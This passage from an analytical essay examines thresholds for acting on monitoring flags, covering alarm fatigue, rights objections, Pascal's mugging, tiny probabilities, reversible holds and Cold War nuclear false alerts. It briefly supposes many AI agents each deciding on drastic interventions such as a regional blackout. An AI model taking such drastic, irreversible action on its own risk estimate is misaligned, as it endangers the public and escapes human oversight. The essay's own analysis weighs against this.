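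Presumably nearly all of those readers had innocent reasons for their interest. Still, the studies measured reactions to news about surveillance, not to false alarms, and public interest in a subject can change for other reasons. They also could not show whether people stopped asking for help, which may matter more for a chatbot. The Finnish teenagers described earlier reached psychiatric services because somebody learned of their threats. A teenager who thinks that confessing violent thoughts will bring the police may tell nobody, and the monitor then loses the evidence it relies on.

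### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The loss of trust is harder to measure, because it builds up over many alarms and does its harm when a real threat comes. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, since about three-quarters of American ones are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that prove false, or one minus precision). With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer advance notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms raised them. This suggests that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more readily or less readily.

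Casualty records do not show whether anyone ignored a warning, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, but the association was weak and is hard to explain. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Respondents' ratings also did not predict whether they had acted. If false alarms do make people complacent, they seem to do so without people noticing how common false alarms are. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

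Later surveys did not find the effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. But this comparison between counties could easily miss a moderate effect, because the ratio was high almost everywhere, averaging about 87%, and was calculated from only about a dozen warnings per county.

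Ukraine's air raid alerts suggest that the number of alarms can matter more than how many are false. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. At first people moved quickly to shelter. By late summer the response was much weaker, and altitude readings gave no sign that people were going underground instead.

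People's response to the alerts faded just as much where fewer recent alerts had been false, which suggests they were not learning to distrust them. It faded more where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks, which looks like fatigue. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties recorded could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Correct alarms can evidently wear people out too, so a more precise monitor would not entirely solve the problem.

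In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded 2.56 million alarms from 461 intensive care patients in 31 days. Many were silent text messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Specialists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. The paper also describes a widely reported death at another hospital, where the monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate but no staff on the unit remembered hearing it. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

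When alarms become more frequent, emergency department staff slow down more in responding to less severe alarms than to the most severe ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to the most severe alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour slowed the response to the others by as much. The data did not distinguish true alarms from false ones, so the results show only the effect of alarm volume.

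Repeated alerts seem to do particular damage. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 clinicians in and around New York responded to more than a million computer reminders about patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. They seem to have been overloaded rather than simply used to the reminders, because their acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

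Some of this neglect is reasonable. For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that less than 1% of alarms called for any action and that the average response took more than ten minutes. A nurse who finishes treating another patient before responding to such an alarm may be applying a sensible action threshold. The danger is that the nurse will treat the rare urgent alarm in the same way, or turn the device off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on portable monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and in some hospitals staff had deliberately disabled them.

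A company's reviewers handle flags all day, so they are more like these nurses and doctors than like people sheltering from a tornado. The hospital evidence therefore supports merging repeated flags on the same user and keeping the most serious flags visibly separate. It also means that a company can't set the threshold by considering each flag alone, because a flag that would be worth checking on its own may not be worth adding to a queue of thousands.

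### The objection from rights

Many people would reject parts of this calculation even if all the numbers were right. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating this as a ratio of harms sets C at 10 and B at 1, so punishment would require a probability of guilt of at least 91%.

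Courts express similar ideas as standards of proof. Pollanen cites a survey in which American federal judges put "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, at about 55% on average, and "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence before a court may detain a defendant as dangerous. By Pollanen's estimate, a "high risk for violence" label is right only 8% to 17% of the time. If it were right 11% of the time, a court that detained everyone with the label would jail eight people who would have done nothing violent for each violent offence it prevented.

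Someone who weighs one harm against another can account for all of this by giving C a higher value. The stronger form of the rights-based view is that no value would be high enough. On this view, the state may punish people for what they have done, but may not lock up a responsible adult because of a statistical prediction. The person could still choose to act differently, and the benefit to others does not make detention fair to them.

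In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk score on everyone who visits its motor vehicle office and detains those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would presumably be appalled. Yet 16% is the risk of rearrest over the same period for defendants whom a Florida tool labels high-risk, and courts use such tools to help decide whom to detain. Mayson argues that an unproven criminal charge gives no clear reason to treat defendants differently from other people who are equally dangerous. If she is right, anyone who would release the visitors must either release the defendants too or find a better reason to hold them. Most users whom an AI monitor flags are like the visitors in that nobody has accused them of anything.

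Defenders of cost-balancing reply that governments already restrain people who have done nothing wrong, for example by quarantining people exposed to a disease and committing some psychiatric patients to hospital. Stevenson and Mayson find it hard to imagine a working government that never did such things. Mayson notes that Blackstone himself accepted many more mistakes in preventive restraint than in punishment. The victims of an attack also have rights, and refusing to act can leave innocent people to die.

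On a rights-based view, jailing a harmless person differs from missing an attack because the state, rather than an attacker, does the harm. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can also make a policy look acceptable even if its false alarms fall repeatedly on the same neighbourhood, as in Pollanen's model of heavily policed groups, while everyone else enjoys the extra safety.

This objection is strong against arrest and detention but weak against asking someone a question, which hardly violates anyone's rights. A society could therefore forbid certain interventions when they are based only on a score, regardless of the calculated costs, and weigh costs when choosing among the rest. The two views would agree about most flags anyway, since a flag that is right once in 10,000 times is far from enough to justify an arrest under either view. They disagree when the possible loss is so large that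 the formula favors harsh action even at a tiny probability.

### Who pays for each mistake

The formula assumes that whoever sets the threshold cares equally about everyone's losses. In practice, the flagged person suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, the victims suffer most of the harm from a missed threat, and the institution that set the threshold mainly faces blame.

Wrongly releasing a defendant draws more blame than wrongly detaining one because the error is much easier to see. After New Jersey reduced its use of money bail, the mother of a murder victim sued the governor, arguing that the reform had freed her son's killer. A detained defendant who would have been harmless if released can't bring a comparable case, because nobody can prove what they would have done. Elected judges know this, and Mayson observes that they are hurt much more politically when a released defendant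 commits a notorious crime than when one fails to appear in court.

The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose a false alarm again does 1 unit of harm and a missed threat does 99, but an agency bears all the harm of a missed threat and only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm. Its threshold will be about 0.1% instead of 1%. Acting on flags just above that threshold will do about ten times as much harm as good on average, though each decision will look prudent to the agency.

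Stevenson and Mayson suspect that something similar explains why American jails hold so many people awaiting trial. They think courts implicitly discount detainees' welfare, perhaps because people think of detainees as already guilty, or because detainees are disproportionately poor, Black or brown. They asked survey respondents to imagine both harms as their own to try to remove that discount.

One remedy is to show decision-makers the errors they don't normally see. Pollanen proposes that every "high risk for violence" label carry a notice of how often such labels are right and how many people a court would have to detain to prevent one offence. Pollanen would not let courts use labels that are right less than 20% of the time to support detention decisions that call for high confidence.

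Institutions can also raise a threshold they think is too low. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters now require stronger evidence before they issue a tornado warning. They raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. The National Weather Service scores its forecasters on both false alarms and missed tornadoes, which probably made the change easier. A company that the public judges only by the attacks it failed to report would have much less reason to raise its threshold.

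## Can a tiny chance of an enormous loss justify acting?

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows, and for the largest catastrophes it becomes tiny. Suppose a monitor looks for plots to kill everyone on Earth, and the only way to stop one is an intervention that kills 1,000 people, such as cutting off a large region's electricity in winter. B is then the roughly 8 billion lives saved if the threat is real, and C is the 1,000 people killed if it isn't. With these values, the formula justifies acting whenever the probability of a real threat is above about 1 in 8 million.

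At that probability, it would take about 8 million interventions to stop one real plot, and the false ones would kill 8 billion people. On average, the interventions would kill as many people as they save. Nobody could carry out all 8 million, because the false ones would kill everyone. A government that carried out 10,000 would kill about 10 million people and have only about a 1 in 800 chance of stopping a real plot.

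In the billion-account example, the odds that an account belonged to a plotter were 1 to 10 million before the monitor flagged anyone, just below this threshold. A single flag raised them to about 1 to 10,100, nearly 800 times the threshold. If each plotter could kill everyone, the formula would seem to justify a lethal intervention for each of the million flagged accounts, which would kill a billion people. But this calculation uses the wrong B, because stopping one plotter saves 8 billion people only if no other plotter succeeds, and the monitor missed one of the plotters.

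### The case for acting anyway

Expected value theory ranks actions by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, which is worse than 1,000 certain ones. People already act on similarly small risks. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates the risk of crossing a road without looking at 8 in a million. People still think it sensible to look, although looking takes only a second and harms no one.

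In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss and politicians tend to delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein compares precaution to insurance and notes that governments reasonably spend a great deal to reduce a fairly low probability of terrorist attack.

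*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals or at making states cooperate. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

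If bombs were that easy to make, the threat of punishment would not be enough, because some people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. States would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious activity to a human officer. The officer can ask for an explanation or send an inspector, and may order an arrest if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

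Without such a system, a frightened government might jail anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Even this policy's 1% threshold is far higher than the formula's, which would be about one in a million if jailing an innocent person were as bad as killing them and the city had a million inhabitants. The policy would also require a better monitor than the one in the billion-account example. If one person in a million is a plotter, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to raise the probability to 1%, and that monitor's ratio was only 990. Police who jailed everyone it flagged would jail about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

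Bostrom's argument concerns a scenario in which catastrophe is almost certain unless states act, so it does not show that a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies harsh action. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance. He also estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, since a few of them might be enough to cause it. A monitor that caught half the plotters would presumably reduce the risk by a similarly small amount.

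### Pascal's mugging

If decisions depend only on expected value, anyone can control them by making a large enough claim. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, described in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

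A monitor that multiplied threatened deaths by their probability would be open to the same trick. A hoaxer could write, in a minute, an anonymous message warning that a pathogen will kill everyone unless the company does what the sender wants. If the message had more than one chance in 8 million of being true, obeying it would be justified under the formula even if doing so killed 1,000 people.

Early in the dialogue, Pascal sensibly replies that there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much. Larger claims are usually harder to believe, and the trick fails if their probability falls at least as fast as their size grows. A limit on the stakes also helps. If only people now alive count, no threat can exceed 8 billion deaths, and at Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected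 loss is less than a millionth of a death. But if a threat that large has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths, and if future generations count too, the limit is far higher.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, separates far-fetched claims from events that are merely unlikely. Suppose a warlord offers, for pocket change, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would take that bet but ignore the mugger, because snow in Los Angeles fits what we know about the world, unlike the mugger's claim to magic. On this view, people may ignore outcomes that depend on theories they scarcely believe. A company could then dismiss a threat of magic, but not a threat of an engineered pathogen. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with realistic estimates of the tiny chance that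 everyday actions will affect humanity's future, so a mugger doesn't need a far-fetched story.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, the report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of X given A. The full probability is:

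P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model had left out a reaction, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

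Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The world population was then 6.5 billion, so limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a probability of disaster below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low. An earlier accelerator had run for five years on a safety report with a flaw that its experts had not noticed.

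When the company allows for the chance that a monitor's score is meaningless, it should use the base rate of 1 in 10 million for that case. Otherwise, it could seem justified in acting on almost any flag, or even without one. Suppose a monitor gives an account a one-in-a-billion chance of belonging to a plotter, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this score is meaningless. Using the base rate, the company would estimate the probability at 1.1 in a billion. With the same figures as before, it would instead estimate one in a million, which is above the threshold for the lethal intervention. Across all billion accounts, that estimate would imply 1,000 plotters, ten times as many as there are.

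Model error therefore matters much less when there is a reliable base rate. Ord and colleagues accept that people can sometimes estimate tiny probabilities well, as in running lotteries. But there is no record of past cases for a new kind of physics experiment or for the first plot to use a new kind of weapon. Doubts about the base rate also apply to every account.

The formula also lowers estimates close to certainty. If a monitor puts the probability of a threat at 99.99%, but there is a one in ten chance that its reasoning is unsound, the true probability could be as low as about 90%. The estimate that an intervention would kill only 1,000 people could also be badly wrong.

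Independent arguments for safety help because all of them must fail before the catastrophe can surprise us. A later safety analysis of the collider argued that any black holes it made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would already know from natural collisions in space that such charged black holes are harmless. If both arguments failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Having several AI models check the same conversation gives less protection because, as Hossain and colleagues found, such models often make the same mistakes.

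### When the intervention could cause the catastrophe

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest version of the principle, which calls for regulating an activity even without evidence that it is likely to do significant harm. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so this version forbids every option.

The same problem affects interventions against catastrophe. Let r be the probability that an intervention itself causes a catastrophe as large as the one it is meant to prevent. In the 8-billion example, acting is worthwhile only if p − r is above about 1 in 8 million. For example, a nuclear-armed government might mistake a sudden regional blackout for the start of an attack. If the flag has one chance in a million of being right, and the blackout has one chance in a million of causing an equally deadly war, the two risks cancel out, leaving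 only the 1,000 deaths. The danger grows if many AI agents make this calculation separately, because any one of them could cause the blackout.

Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer critics who say that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will somehow end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Specific evidence can break such a tie. If a user who talks about spreading a disease has also bought the materials to do it, p rises and r stays the same. Asking the user a question has an r close to zero, so this objection applies mainly to drastic interventions.

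Large precautions against future threats have a similar problem. Bostrom grants that a system able to stop every plotter could also help a despotic government stay in power, perhaps permanently. But building a system carefully in calm times might keep people from building a more dangerous one in a panic. Nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities, or accepting them

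Philosophers disagree about whether to rely on expected value when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every possible answer has an uncomfortable consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by about 0.1% of its previous value. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living past that night.

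Any theory that ranks gambles must have at least one of three flaws. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of something good enough above a sure thing, however good the sure thing is. Under a timid theory, a larger prize sometimes can't make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize is. A theory with the third flaw allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

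The same holds for losses. Under a reckless theory, it would be right to accept the certain loss of a billion lives to remove a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe. Under a timid theory, it would sometimes be right to accept a vastly worse catastrophe to make catastrophe very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for losses than for gains. Expected value theory would need a limit on how bad things can get to avoid recklessness, and they doubt there is one, because an extra year of suffering seems no less bad when it follows many others.

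*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This gives a reason to refuse the mugger, but somebody has to choose the cutoff. A cutoff of one in a million would rule out killing 1,000 people at the threshold of 1 in 8 million, while a cutoff of one in a billion would not.

The result also depends on how people divide up a risk. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute (EA Forum). *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same objection about roads, since someone who ignored the risk of each crossing would never look. Suppose a company ignores risks below one in a million and knows that 100 of its billion accounts belong to plotters. Before screening, each account has a 1 in 10 million chance of belonging to a plotter, so a company that considered them separately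 would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst possible outcomes, except to break ties, but they still think it is too timid. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with the situation does not solve the problem.

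Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the extreme verdict that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than a modest gain that is certain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

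Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse. Under a theory that avoids extreme verdicts, the best choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. For example, if there is a limit to how much value the world can contain, the worth of saving a life now depends on how close past lives have brought the world to that limit. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

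### Where the positions agree

These views often recommend the same action. The table compares them on three decisions. The cheap check is the automated one from the billion-account example, where it costs a cent per flag and about one flag in 10,000 is correct. In the other two decisions, a flag has a one-in-a-million chance of being right about a plot to kill everyone, and the only available intervention kills 1,000 people.

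| View | Run the cheap check? | Kill 1,000 people to stop the possible plot? | Do so if that is equally likely to cause such a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, however small the probability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Value has an upper limit | Yes | Depends on the limit | No |
| Some rights outweigh any benefit | Yes | No | No |

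The views disagree only about the middle question, and the answer to it also depends on whose lives count. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be the worst part of human extinction. If extinction would end 8 billion present lives and prevent 800 billion future ones, counting the future lives would lower the threshold from about 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 800 million.

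The middle question also assumes that the company knows the probability is one in a million. In practice, there are hardly any past cases from which to measure the monitor's sensitivity or the base rate. A company that wanted to act would also need evidence that intervening was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to start one.

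## How much does it matter that an intervention can be undone?

A company that cannot estimate the probability of a threat can often learn more before acting drastically. Whether it should wait depends partly on which of its choices it could undo. A reversible intervention makes a false alarm less harmful and leaves the company free to change course when better evidence arrives. Economists have worked out how much that freedom is worth.

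### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the extra value of a choice that lets people act on what they learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied the idea to irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

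Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or 100. The valley is worth 50 on average, so the dam looks better by 10. But a survey will settle the valley's value within a year, and postponing the dam for that year costs 5. If the planners wait, half the time they will keep a valley worth 100, and half the time they will build a dam worth 60. That averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the delay, which is 15 better than building now. Planners who compare only the averages will flood too many valleys, and Henry showed that this is true even if they are not averse to risk.

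*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how economists' two measures of option value are related. One is the value of learning to planners who have already decided to wait. In the example this is 20, since without the survey they would build the dam and get 60 instead of 80. The other is the net gain from waiting, which is 15 after subtracting the cost of delay. A company can use the second measure to decide whether to wait.

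The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the argument requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Without the survey, waiting would cost 5 and bring no benefit. Similarly, a company that suspends an account can restore it later, but if nobody reviews the case, the suspension is effectively permanent.

Planners surveying a valley can wait for the results because the valley will still be there afterward. Anyone watching for catastrophes may not be able to wait, since a plotter could poison the water supply while a reviewer is still checking. Doing nothing can therefore be as irreversible as an arrest. The most useful interventions are those that make an attack harder for a while without doing lasting harm to a harmless user.

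### A hold and a check

Suppose a flag has a 1% chance of being right. Acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 100, and missing a real threat causes a loss of 5,000. The company can also place a temporary hold on the account while it checks the case, at a loss of 3. If the threat is real, the attack has a 10% chance of coming before the check ends. For simplicity, assume that acting in time always stops the attack and that the check always gives the right answer.

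If the company acts now, it has a 99% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 99. If it ignores the flag, it has a 1% chance of losing 5,000, an expected loss of 50. If it holds and checks, it loses 3 and has a 0.1% chance of losing another 5,000, for a total expected loss of 8.

| Expected loss | Flag right 1% of the time | Flag right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 99 | 90 |
| Ignore | 50 | 500 |
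| Hold and check | 8 | 53 |

At 10%, holding is still best, but its advantage depends on how soon an attack might come. If s is the chance that a real attack comes before the check ends, holding costs 3 + 500s. That exceeds 90, the cost of acting now, when s is above about 17%. At 1%, acting now is never best, because even ignoring the flag costs less.

When s is 10%, the hold is the best response to any flag with between about a 0.07% and a 16% chance of being right. If the company could only act on a flag or ignore it, it would act on any flag with more than about a 2% chance. So when a hold does little harm, the company should interfere slightly with many more people and drastically with far fewer. The range shrinks when time is short. If s were 30%, the company should act at once on any flag with more than about a 6% chance of being right.

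A less reliable check does not change the conclusion much. If it missed 10% of the real threats and wrongly condemned 5% of harmless users, the expected loss from holding a user with a 1% chance of being dangerous would rise from 8 to about 17, still well below 50. A more serious problem is that a hold may warn the plotter. If a user with a 10% chance of being dangerous noticed the hold and hurried, raising s from 10% to 20%, the expected loss from holding would be 103, and acting now would be better.

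### A ladder of interventions

Most companies can use more than one kind of hold. The table lists seven steps for the water works case, from mild to drastic, and gives each a threshold, which is the probability above which the step is better than doing nothing. The thresholds for asking, blocking and referring come from the earlier table of interventions, and the others are invented on the same scale.

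| Step | In the water works case | What may remain after the company undoes it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Keep the conversation for review | Copies of a private conversation | 0.1% |
| Ask | Ask what the user is working on | Some offence | 1% |
| Delay | Hold the reply for an hour | A lost hour | 2% |
| Restrict | Refuse questions about utilities for a week | A late chapter | 3% |
| Block | Suspend the account | Missed deadlines and lost work | 5% |
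| Refer | Report the user to the police | A police file and suspicious neighbours | 10% |
| Disable | Shut down the water works | Harm to households that went without water | 60% |

The last threshold is high because a shutdown hurts thousands of households even when the threat is real. If the shutdown does 600 units of harm either way and prevents an attack that would do 1,000, then C is 600 and B is only 400. The order of the steps can also change, because if a hospital runs its records through the account, suspending the account could do more harm than a phone call from the police.

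The American missile warning system responded to possible attacks in stages. After two false alerts in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of conference call in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held the first whenever a sensor picked up something that needed explaining, more senior officers joined the second, and the third would have included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 3,703 routine calls at the first level and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases reached the second level, and none reached the third. All four were false alarms, although one began with a real Soviet training launch. The system could use sensitive sensors because the first response to a detection was only a phone call.

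### When to stop gathering evidence

A ladder needs a rule for when to stop checking and decide. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised one, the sequential probability ratio test, for inspecting wartime supplies. The inspector first chooses a tolerable false positive rate, α, and a tolerable share of missed cases, β. After each piece of evidence, the inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the evidence so far. The inspector treats the case as real if the product reaches about (1 − β)/α, clears it if the product falls to about β/(1 − α), and otherwise keeps checking.

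Suppose a reviewer accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of missing a plotter. The limits are then 990 and about 0.01. The reviewer asks the user a series of questions, where a suspicious answer is ten times as likely to come from a plotter and a reassuring one is ten times as likely to come from a harmless user. The reviewer clears the user once reassuring answers outnumber suspicious ones by two, and treats the threat as real once suspicious answers outnumber reassuring ones by three. On average, a harmless user answers 2.4 questions and a plotter 3.6. A questionnaire of fixed length would need eight questions to be as accurate. No other test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average.

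Wald's limits don't account for the base rate, and in the billion-account example a likelihood ratio of 990 was far too low. A company should therefore start from the prior odds and stop gathering evidence when the resulting probability crosses an action threshold. To move a user from 1% to the 10% needed for a referral, the reviewer needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11.

The answers also have to be independent, as with repeated checks. If the user explains every suspicious remark by mentioning the thriller, the tenth mention adds almost nothing to the first.

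*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a similar rule for businesses deciding when to build a factory they can't resell. They should build only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of what they would learn. For a catastrophe monitor, the main risk of waiting is that the attack happens first. If that risk rises every hour, the company should act on weaker evidence as time passes, unless the new evidence is reassuring.

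### False warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case of an irreversible response under time pressure. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less. Launching in return could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so it would have had limited benefit even if the attack was real, and it would have started a nuclear war if the alarm was false. The main argument for launching quickly was that an attack might destroy the weapons and commanders needed to retaliate.

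On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the president's national security adviser, Odom (1979) writes that the duty officer considered bringing the defence secretary into the call, but no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had picked up a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit.

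Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on the live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed the warnings. According to an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers at other command posts saw within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that they ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that by then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

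A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the alerts of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. In the early hours of 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. The duty controller ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

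Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had doubted the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault, and when it succeeded on 6 June, the crews ran to their aircraft again.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to recognize. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The think tank Chatham House reconstructed the response of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, mostly from his later interviews. Petrov checked readings from the system's other satellites, and they agreed with the warning. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he thought the system could not justify such confidence. Poor weather prevented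 a visual check. He thought the odds that the warning was real were 50/50, and he reported a false alarm.

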